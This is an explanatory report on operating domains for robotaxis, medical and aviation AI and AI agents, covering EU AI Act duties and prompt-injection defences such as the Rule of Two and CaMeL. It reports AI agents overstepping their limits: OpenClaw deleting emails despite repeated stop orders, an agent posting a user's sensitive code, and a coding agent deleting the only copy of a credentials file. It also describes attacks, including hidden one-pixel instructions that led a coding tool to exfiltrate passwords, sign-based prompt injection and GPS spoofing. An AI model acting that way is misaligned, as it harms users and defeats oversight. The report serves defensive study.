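Scharre's point about copies of a weapon applies here, since every Waymo car had the same fallback and needed help at the same time. A UK paper on the UN group's current agenda raises the possibility of new requirements for what a system must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

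### Widening and narrowing the domain

Monitoring after approval shows whether a manufacturer set the system's operating domain correctly. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls operational experience the true test of these systems.

Serious crashes are rare, so regulators also want warning signs that appear earlier. The European Commission tested several on a US dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which rated a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but most individual alarms would be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

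Under guidance proposed for the UN rules, a company may not need to change its approved domain to expand into a new area if conditions there fall within that domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must amend the safety case if the new area has different traffic laws. The robotaxi company could probably add a similar suburb easily, but adding a city across the border would take more work.

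California keeps tighter control. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must state their operating domain to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company needs the DMV's approval to extend the domain. The Public Utilities Commission separately licenses paid passenger services.

For example, in 2021 the California DMV allowed Cruise to operate driverless cars in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in weather no worse than light rain or light fog. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed paid rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet, with no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night. After the October crash the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

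The permits worked well for reacting to problems, because the DMV could shrink the service within days without proving in court that the cars were defective. The permits did less to prevent the October crash, which happened inside the approved domain.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla declared an operating domain for Autopilot but for years did little to enforce it. The manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was for highways with limited access, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. In May 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida was using Autopilot on a highway where other traffic could cross. The car drove under a lorry turning across the road, and the driver died.

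In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US but can't issue rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to restrict driver assistance to the conditions they had designed it for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to develop a way to check that they had done so.

The other five carmakers replied to the recommendation, but Tesla had not formally done so four years later. Tesla told the NTSB's investigators that domain limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable. NHTSA had no plans to develop the check and preferred to rely on its power to investigate defects. In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla driver.

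Tesla's argument has some merit. A driver can see roadworks that are missing from a map, and may find steering assistance useful on a quiet road outside the official domain. But the driver has to be paying attention, which is less likely when the system works well most of the time. Restricting a system to certain roads was also technically possible. In 2017 General Motors launched Super Cruise, which worked only on about 130,000 miles of highway that the company had mapped.

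In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to update their software. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver's attention, including when the driver used the steering feature away from suitable highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings could lose access to the feature. The NTSB had asked for the feature to be confined to the roads it was meant for, but the recall did not do this.

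NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It opened another the same day to check whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. Part of the fix required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot ran through the end of a road and killed a woman. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and the jury gave Tesla a third of the blame. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from working on such roads.

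In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada and promoted its more capable "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" instead. This system still needs an attentive driver, but Tesla designed it for city streets as well as highways. A wider declared domain leaves fewer places where a driver can misuse the system, but it requires the system to handle much harder roads.

The 2026 UN rules leave out assisted driving, CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving systems, but that guidance is voluntary, and comments stay open until July 2027. So a car that depends on a distracted human can face weaker domain rules than one that drives itself. Tesla accepts a boundary when only the company can be blamed, as with its robotaxi service, launched in Austin in 2025, which operates only within a mapped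 area.

### Attacks inside the domain

An operating domain describes roads and weather but includes very little about attackers. An attacker can alter a stop sign on a dry, well-lit, fully mapped street without violating any condition on the EU's list.

The EU regulation judges a system by its overall risk compared with a human driver in similar conditions. This is an average, so it has the same weakness as the payment agent's test on old invoices. The regulation defines critical scenarios as including conditions with an "exceptionally low probability", but an attacker can create such conditions repeatedly. It also requires protection against unauthorised access to the system, but an attacker can change a road sign without accessing the car's computers.

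In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato and colleagues (2024) attacked sign recognition with an infrared laser. People can't see the light, but some cameras detect it, and its reflection from a sign can make the software misread the sign. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time in stationary indoor tests and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors with the camera in a moving vehicle.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published sign attacks on commercial vehicles and found that the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they often failed on others. One likely reason for the lower rate is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have seen it.

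Repeated attempts usually help an attacker, but this memory means that an attack meant to hide a sign must succeed every time the car looks. Suppose a car looks at a stop sign 20 times as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign with 95% probability each time, independently. The chance that the attack hides it every time is only 0.95^20, or about 36%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one false sighting may be enough.

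A narrow geographic domain provides another defence. If the robotaxi company has mapped every stop sign in its 100 square kilometres, its cars can stop at a junction even when the sign has disappeared. Combining the map with the camera is valuable because they fail for different reasons. Newer systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task depend less on detailed maps, according to a Japanese paper for the UN group. This makes them cheaper to introduce in new cities, but it may also remove a check on what the cameras see.

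A UK proposal for the UN guidance says that an automated driving system needs a strategy for instructions from police and other road safety agents, which may come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. A car must follow these instructions to be safe, but anybody can write a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) tested this form of prompt injection by showing signs with misleading commands to AI models that read images and text. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of their driving tests, although the driving model was a research system and not a commercial robotaxi.

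Satellite positioning is another target, because a car may use it to check whether it is still inside its domain. In 2019 the security company Regulus Cyber sent false signals to a Tesla following a route on a highway. The car slowed down and turned off at the wrong place. False signals could also make a robotaxi stop in the middle of its service area, or keep driving after leaving it.

A March 2026 amendment to the EU rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), addresses this problem when no attack is involved. To prevent needless stops, it allows a self-parking car that only appears to leave its domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, to continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. Under attack, though, the confirmation is useful only if it comes from a different source, such as cameras or markers on the walls.

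Attackers can also trigger the fallback deliberately. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet immobilised it until someone removed the cone. A car that stops in uncertain situations is unlikely to run anyone over but very easy to disable. Making it stop less readily would reduce the nuisance but increase the danger from real obstacles. Sending someone to remove the cone is a better answer, if the company has enough staff nearby.

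### What confinement costs

A small service area excludes more trips than its size suggests, because a trip has to start and end inside it. If the two ends are independent,

*share of trips served = (share of trip ends inside the area)² × share of time the service is open*

If the robotaxi company's area contains 70% of the city's trip ends and bad weather closes the service 5% of the time, it can serve about 47% of trips. Expanding the area to cover 90% of trip ends would raise the share of trips served to 77%, while driving in all weather without expanding would add only two percentage points. Real trips tend to be short and local, so the shares would be higher, but a company in a dry city should still usually expand its area before it works on driving in snow.

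The formula understates the disruption from bad weather in another way. Demand for taxis rises when it rains, so closing for 5% of the hours could mean refusing far more than 5% of the trips. A storm also stops the whole fleet at once, and a city that depended on robotaxis would need another way to move people that day.

Limits on hours and roads can reduce a service's usefulness even more. Cruise's first deployment permit covered only eight hours a day, at night, when fewer people travel. A ban on motorways still lets cars reach every address but makes long trips unattractive, because a 30-kilometre trip takes about 50 minutes at an average of 35 km/h, compared with 20 minutes at 90 km/h.

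Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, but didn't offer motorway trips to the public until November 2025. Its growth suggests that a strict domain doesn't have to keep a service small for ever. It reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and about 400,000 in early 2026, when it was operating in six US metropolitan areas.

The EU has also widened its rules first where mistakes do least damage. Its simplified approval scheme for driverless vehicles allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The March 2026 amendment allows that limit to be lifted for self-parking cars, which may not exceed 30 km/h. At that speed, a car has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 60 km/h and can stop in under nine metres even with gentle braking. In return, the EU holds these cars to a stricter standard, requiring them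 to avoid hitting anything in their path.

Refusing a trip can also reduce safety, because the passenger may drive instead. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. If that estimate is right, keeping the cars out of a neighbourhood they could handle leaves its residents with more dangerous traffic. But Waymo had already judged its cars ready for the places and conditions in the comparison, so the estimate can't show how safe they would be in a city with heavy snow.

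## Operating domains for general-purpose AI and agents

A robotaxi company can describe its operating domain in streets, speeds and weather, but companies that sell general-purpose AI have nothing so easy to measure. The same assistant may draft a wedding speech and rank job applicants, and customers pay for it partly because it can do both. European lawmakers have therefore defined the boundary by a system's purpose.

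### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider supplies it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It states the intended purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising, so a careless advertising claim can widen that purpose.

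An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking exams. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the duties in the table below wouldn't apply to the payment agent, even if it had access to an account holding millions. The high-risk category is for threats to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. An example from another field would be a driver turning on Autopilot away from the highway. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that such misuse doesn't in itself become part of the intended purpose. The provider still has to assess its risks.

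| Article | Who must act | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Assess and reduce the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and known circumstances that could cause harm |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system suitably accurate, robust to errors and resistant to attack |
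| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend it if a serious risk appears |

Tesla argued that the driver decides where Autopilot is suitable. An employer using a high-risk hiring tool won't have that freedom, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions. But the Act doesn't generally require the tool to detect when it is being used outside its intended purpose, whereas a driverless car in the EU has to detect the limits of its operating domain. If a manager chooses a finance director with a tool designed to screen warehouse staff, the tool may still rank the candidates.

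Article 15 addresses attackers more explicitly than the lists of road conditions that define a car's operating domain. It covers tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The measures it requires only have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and it sets no maximum attack success rate.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published only one standard, on quality management, so providers have no finished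 standard for how much robustness is enough.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a product before the cut-off date can keep selling that product without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Few AI agents will probably keep this exemption for long, because companies update them so often.

### General-purpose systems with high-risk uses

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Among other duties, a model's developer must give those companies documentation about what the model can and can't do. The high-risk category applies to the finished system, so a recruitment tool is high-risk whether it runs on a small model trained only on CVs or on a general-purpose model.

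An assistant sold for no particular purpose is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose counting high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The exclusion would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, so a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the provider's advertisements promoted the same uses.

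The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a demanding standard. Many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. However, the guidelines wouldn't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

Under the draft, ranking job applicants is foreseeable misuse if the provider sells a narrow product, but it can become an intended use if the provider sells a broad one. This is odd but partly reasonable, because a company that profits from breadth should accept the duties that come with it. However, the easiest way to comply is to rewrite the marketing materials, which leaves the assistant just as able to rank applicants.

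Customers can also make a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. A company that does this takes on the provider's duties, even if it bought a general-purpose system from someone else. Suppose the personnel department sees that the payment agent reads PDFs well and has it rank the CVs arriving in another mailbox. This might take two lines of new instructions and no new software, but the company may now be the provider of a high-risk recruitment system and would need to manage its risks, test it and document it.

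CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that an agent's intended purpose can be harder to discern, and that operators must anticipate which changes will bring new obligations. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a customer becomes a provider. Having a person check a system's rankings wouldn't change its classification, because human involvement doesn't alter what the system is for. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* makes this point and adds that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

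### Medical devices and aircraft

For years, medical regulators have approved software for a written intended use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this damage. It excluded pregnant patients and named a single model of camera. The software can give only two results, either to see an eye specialist or to be screened again in a year, and it gives neither result if the photographs are too poor.

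In a trial with 900 patients, IDx-DR correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild damage and 90% of those without. A clinic can use these figures because it can check whether its own patients and camera match those in the trial. A general-purpose chatbot might score as well on the same photographs, but its buyer couldn't assume the result held for a different camera or for children.

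The boundary limits manufacturers more than doctors, since American doctors may generally use an authorised device for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed. In Europe, the AI Act will add a duty to follow the instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, as diagnostic software often is, or a safety component of one.

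The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting the AI Act's requirements to aircraft. Its 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework to the rules for particular kinds of aviation.

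EASA distinguishes the operating domain of the whole system from that of its machine-learning part. For example, an aircraft might be able to land at night even though the camera software that helps the pilot find the runway works only in daylight. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of restricting such software to between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They also describe guidance that requires the operator to monitor whether conditions during flight match the training data. A clock is enough to enforce the time restriction, but a statistical test is needed to recognise a kind of haze that never appeared in the training images.

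Before approval, the developer must also show that its evidence covers the machine-learning part's entire domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the difficulty of doing this when many conditions vary at once. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the domain.

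Complete coverage of possible inputs is infeasible for systems that accept language. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^200, or 10^800, possible texts of 200 words. Most are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that aren't, and an attacker needs only one that works. No instrument can measure an email's intended effect on its reader as a pilot's instruments measure height and visibility.

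EASA's concept paper covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts. The website mefby quotes it as placing artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do anything, outside "what can presently be certified". Today's chatbots aren't necessarily artificial general intelligence, but a developer would still have to define a chatbot's job before putting it in a cockpit. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA also proposed that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how heavily people rely on the system.

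Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about military agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They found that current evidence can't support broad claims about how an agent will behave, but that better methods could support narrower ones, such as claims about a mission with fixed limits. Agents that keep a memory are particularly hard to evaluate, because an agent that has spent a week learning about its surroundings may behave differently than it did in testing.

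### A written domain for the payment agent

A general-purpose model can have an operating domain, then, if a company writes one for the particular job. The payment agent's might look like this:

| Part of the domain | Rule | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | Addresses on the supplier list, with a check that the email really came from there | A clerk gets the email and the agent never sees it |
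| Documents | One PDF invoice in English, up to five pages | A clerk reads it |
| Readable data | The invoice, that supplier's record and its open orders | The database refuses the request |
| Tools | Look up an order and submit a payment | The agent has no other tools |
| Payees | Bank accounts that staff have confirmed by phone | The payment software rejects the payment |
| Amounts | Up to $2,000 per invoice and $50,000 a day | The invoice waits for a clerk |
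| Hours | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on working days | The invoice waits until the next working day |
| Fallback | Leave the invoice unpaid and alert a named employee | If nobody replies within an hour, the payment software suspends the agent |

Under these rules, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't send money to a new account or keep making payments from Friday evening until Monday. The worst remaining case is probably a dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's mailbox and can also access its bank account. The fallback, suspending the agent, is also much safer than stopping a robotaxi, which can block an ambulance, because an unpaid invoice usually does no harm for a day or two. An attacker could still send enough strange invoices to get the agent suspended, so the company needs a clerk who can take over.

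The domain costs some usefulness. Suppose that 90% of invoices come from listed senders, 95% meet the rules on documents and orders, and 90% are under $2,000. If these are independent,

*share of invoices inside the domain = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 77%*

Of 200 invoices a day, the agent would handle 154 and clerks would handle 46. At five minutes each, the clerks would spend nearly four hours on them, compared with almost 17 hours if they did all 200. The company would still get about three-quarters of the saving it would get if the agent handled every invoice.

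The daily limit causes more trouble at the end of the month. If invoices inside the domain average $300, payments on an ordinary day total about $46,000, just under the limit. But when 2,000 invoices arrive at once, the agent's share is about $460,000, which would take ten working days to pay. The company could raise the limit for those few days, but a fraudster who learned of this could time an attack to match. Clerks could instead release the invoices in batches, which would avoid that risk but take up their time.

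A written domain should also have an end date. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate for each deployment, stating its scope, conditions and expiry date. The issuer could revoke the certificate after a serious incident. To get one, a system would need a minimum score on each of five measures, including risk and human control. The scoring needs work, because the paper defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score for it, so a harmless system would fail unless the scale is reversed. The expiry date is more useful, since the payment agent's authority could lapse every three months, and whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, until someone has repeated the tests.

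### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs will satisfy every written rule but still be unlike anything in the agent's tests. Engineers try to catch these with out-of-distribution detection, which measures how far a new input lies from those the system has already handled. *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers this kind of monitoring for software that spots other aircraft through a camera.

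With a single number, such as the amount on an invoice, the test is simple:

*distance = |new value − average of past values| ÷ standard deviation of past values*

The standard deviation measures how much past values usually vary. Suppose one supplier's invoices average $300 with a standard deviation of $50, and the detector raises an alarm for any invoice more than 3 standard deviations from the average. An $88,000 invoice is 1,754 standard deviations away and triggers the alarm, but a false invoice for $440 is only 2.8 away and passes.

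To check a whole document, software first converts the text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The detector then compares this list with those of past invoices. This works well when a supplier sends a delivery note by mistake or a scanner fault garbles the page.

A detector that measures how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is, works badly against a careful attacker. If a fraudster changes only the quantity on a genuine invoice, the result will look more normal to the detector than a legitimate invoice from a new supplier with an unfamiliar layout. Unlike fog, which doesn't adapt to an aircraft's sensors, a fraudster may well study a company's invoices in order to imitate them. Attackers can also target the detector itself, as Nasr and colleagues did.

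A patient attacker can even change what the detector treats as normal. If the detector learns from recent invoices, a supplier that raises its bills by 5% a month may never trigger it, though a $300 bill would grow to $968 in two years. A check against the agreed price would catch this in the first month.

A stricter detector produces more false alarms. Suppose it flags 1% of honest invoices and 90% of malicious ones, and one invoice in 10,000 is malicious. For every 10,000 invoices, it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch, on average, 0.9 malicious invoices. A clerk who finds nothing wrong with the first hundred flagged invoices will probably check the next one less carefully. Detection is still worth having, mainly for accidents and clumsy attacks, but the limits on payees and amounts have to hold when it misses something.

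### Boundaries that exist only in an instruction

The easiest way to give an agent an operating domain is to describe it in the agent's instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

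Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's messages, which include three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. The agent carried on, and one of its notes was to "keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the host computer to shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes a mass deletion, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

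Yue thinks this happened because the real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Yue thinks the summary left out the instruction to wait. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This seems to contradict Yue's account, but a model's description of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, and the agent may just have been agreeing with an angry user.

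The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Inbox size was therefore an unwritten condition of the agent's operating domain. Yue had also tried to make the agent more cautious by deleting every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions, regardless of what the agent remembered. It would not have hindered the agent's work at that stage, because the agent only needed to read emails to make suggestions. Once Yue had approved some deletions, she could have let the agent carry out only those.

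*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, measured how often agents overstep. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions and developed them into 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it posts some of the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

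No access controls blocked the forbidden action in these tasks, and the agent could always finish the job without it. The researchers tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort (roughly, how long a model thinks before acting) and with three sets of software for running agents. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included an action that the user hadn't authorised. The best combination of model and software did so in 10.5% of runs and the worst in 26.6%.

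| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm, or wouldn't | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Some tasks included malicious instructions, but the agents overstepped more often in matched versions of the same tasks that applied ordinary pressures instead. One likely reason is that developers have trained their models harder against prompt injection than against excessive helpfulness. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping could be due to chance.

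An agent's task completion rate, which buyers often use to judge it, does not show whether it stays within bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks, yet one had the best result for overstepping and the other had the worst. Across all the combinations, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and staying within bounds.

The tasks came from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the 19.2% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work. It could also be too low for these tasks, since the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had specified in advance. Agents that consulted the user overstepped less, but they may have been more careful in other ways too. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, whereas a busy person might approve some.

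SmarterArticles also describes an earlier study of coding agents, led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University, in which there was no attacker either. One agent, asked to clean up some files, deleted files indiscriminately, including the only copy of a file of login credentials.

A line such as "never pay more than $2,000" is still worth including in the payment agent's instructions, because it will often prevent an attempt that would fail anyway, but the payment software has to enforce the limit. The company should also add a row to its written domain requiring the agent to start a new session for each invoice. Its instructions then stay short enough that they don't need summarising, even when 2,000 invoices arrive on the same day.

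## Separating untrusted input from sensitive data and powerful actions

A company can assume that a malicious invoice will sometimes fool its payment agent, and can design the surrounding software to keep the harm small. It has to decide what the model can access and whether untrusted text can ever influence a consequential action.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The oldest rule of this kind is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. The payment agent's written domain follows this rule because it includes only tools for looking up orders and submitting payments.

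*MATRA* (2026), a study of ways to attack OpenClaw, applies the rule to language models. A malicious instruction runs with whatever permissions the agent has, so those permissions determine how much damage it can do. *MATRA* recommends read-only database accounts, lists of allowed commands, and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment with limited network access). No single control was enough. A sandbox stopped OpenClaw from leaking data through the commands it ran, but the agent could still leak it in a message, or in formatted text that makes the reader's software contact an outside server.

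Even a program with minimal permissions can use them on behalf of someone who should not have them. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a term that the programmer Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 and David C applies to language models. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

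The same problem arises when instructions in an invoice lead the payment agent to pay a stranger. The bank sees a valid login and a payment within the limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised. To prevent the wrong payment, the software also has to check where the request came from.

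### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker could use an agent to steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Willison also keeps a list of cases. In one, PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, through a web page that appeared to be a guide for programmers. The page contained instructions in one-pixel type. The model collected passwords and code from the user's files, then sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

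The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hijacked payment agent can lose $50,000 without exposing private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the test to include harmful actions. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session.

| Property, in Meta's words | How the payment agent has it | How to remove it |
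|---|---|---|
| [A] "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" | It reads invoices from outside | Staff type in the details of each invoice |
| [B] "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | It uses supplier records and the company's bank account | It runs on test data only |
| [C] "An agent can change state or communicate externally" | It submits payments | It drafts payments for a clerk to submit |

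A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context (the text the model is working from). If a job needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

An agent can sometimes safely change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files. If the connection were restored afterwards, an instruction the agent had read on the web could make it send those files out.

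The rule treats each property as present or absent, though most are matters of degree. Meta's example of an agent without the first property is an email assistant that reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. But an attacker who breaks into the account of a friend or known supplier can send messages from it. The rule is most useful for finding the weak point in a design. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. It also warns that the rule doesn't replace least privilege.

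### How CaMeL handles a malicious invoice

Applying the Rule of Two to a whole agent prevents it from doing many useful jobs. Some designs instead apply the same idea to individual pieces of data, so that one system can both read untrusted input and take powerful actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

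The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, which uses one large language model (LLM) to plan and another to read untrusted input.

Suppose an employee tells the payment agent to pay the invoice in the newest email from a supplier called Acme Paper. CaMeL would proceed as follows.

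1. The planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else, then writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as an amount.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The planning model can refer to a value by name but never sees it.
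5. Before each action, the interpreter checks those origins against a policy. For payments, the policy might require that the bank account come from the company's records and that the amount match an open order.

The program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_attachment(newest_email("Acme Paper"))
amount, order = reading_model("Find the total and order number", invoice)
account = supplier_record("Acme Paper").account
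pay(account, amount, order)
```

Suppose the invoice contains hidden instructions to pay $88,000 to a new account and email the supplier list to a stranger. The planning model can't follow them, because it finished the program without access to the invoice. The reading model might follow them, but it can't send money or email, so the worst it can do is return a false value. If it returns $88,000 as the amount, the interpreter blocks the payment because the amount doesn't match the order.

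CaMeL can also stop attacks that contain no obvious instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary agent whose user asked it to pay a bill in a file. An attacker had added a false account number and a notice that the payment destination had changed. A prompt injection detector let the bill through, and the agent paid the attacker. The policy above would block this payment because the account number came from the bill, however the bill was worded. It would also block payment of an honest bill from a new supplier until an employee had confirmed and recorded the supplier's account.

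Programs also combine values, so these systems need a rule for the result. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the usual one:

*a combined value is trusted only if all its parts are trusted*

*people who may see a combined value = people who may see every part of it*

For example, suppose Acme is allowed to see its own price list, its rival Birch is allowed to see its own, and the company's staff are allowed to see both. Only the staff are then allowed to see a comparison of the two. If a malicious invoice leads the agent to try to email the comparison to Acme, the check blocks the email.

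*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner works one step at a time and can choose to read hidden values. Once the planner reads one, the system treats the planner's later decisions as influenced by untrusted text and restricts which actions the planner can take.

### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns and try them on ten example systems. One is the dual LLM pattern, and another is "code-then-execute", which CaMeL uses. The other four need less engineering.

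| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A customer service bot sends a link to the customer's last order | Choose an action from the list, if the attacker is the customer |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | An assistant emails today's calendar to the user's boss | Change the text of the email but not the recipient |
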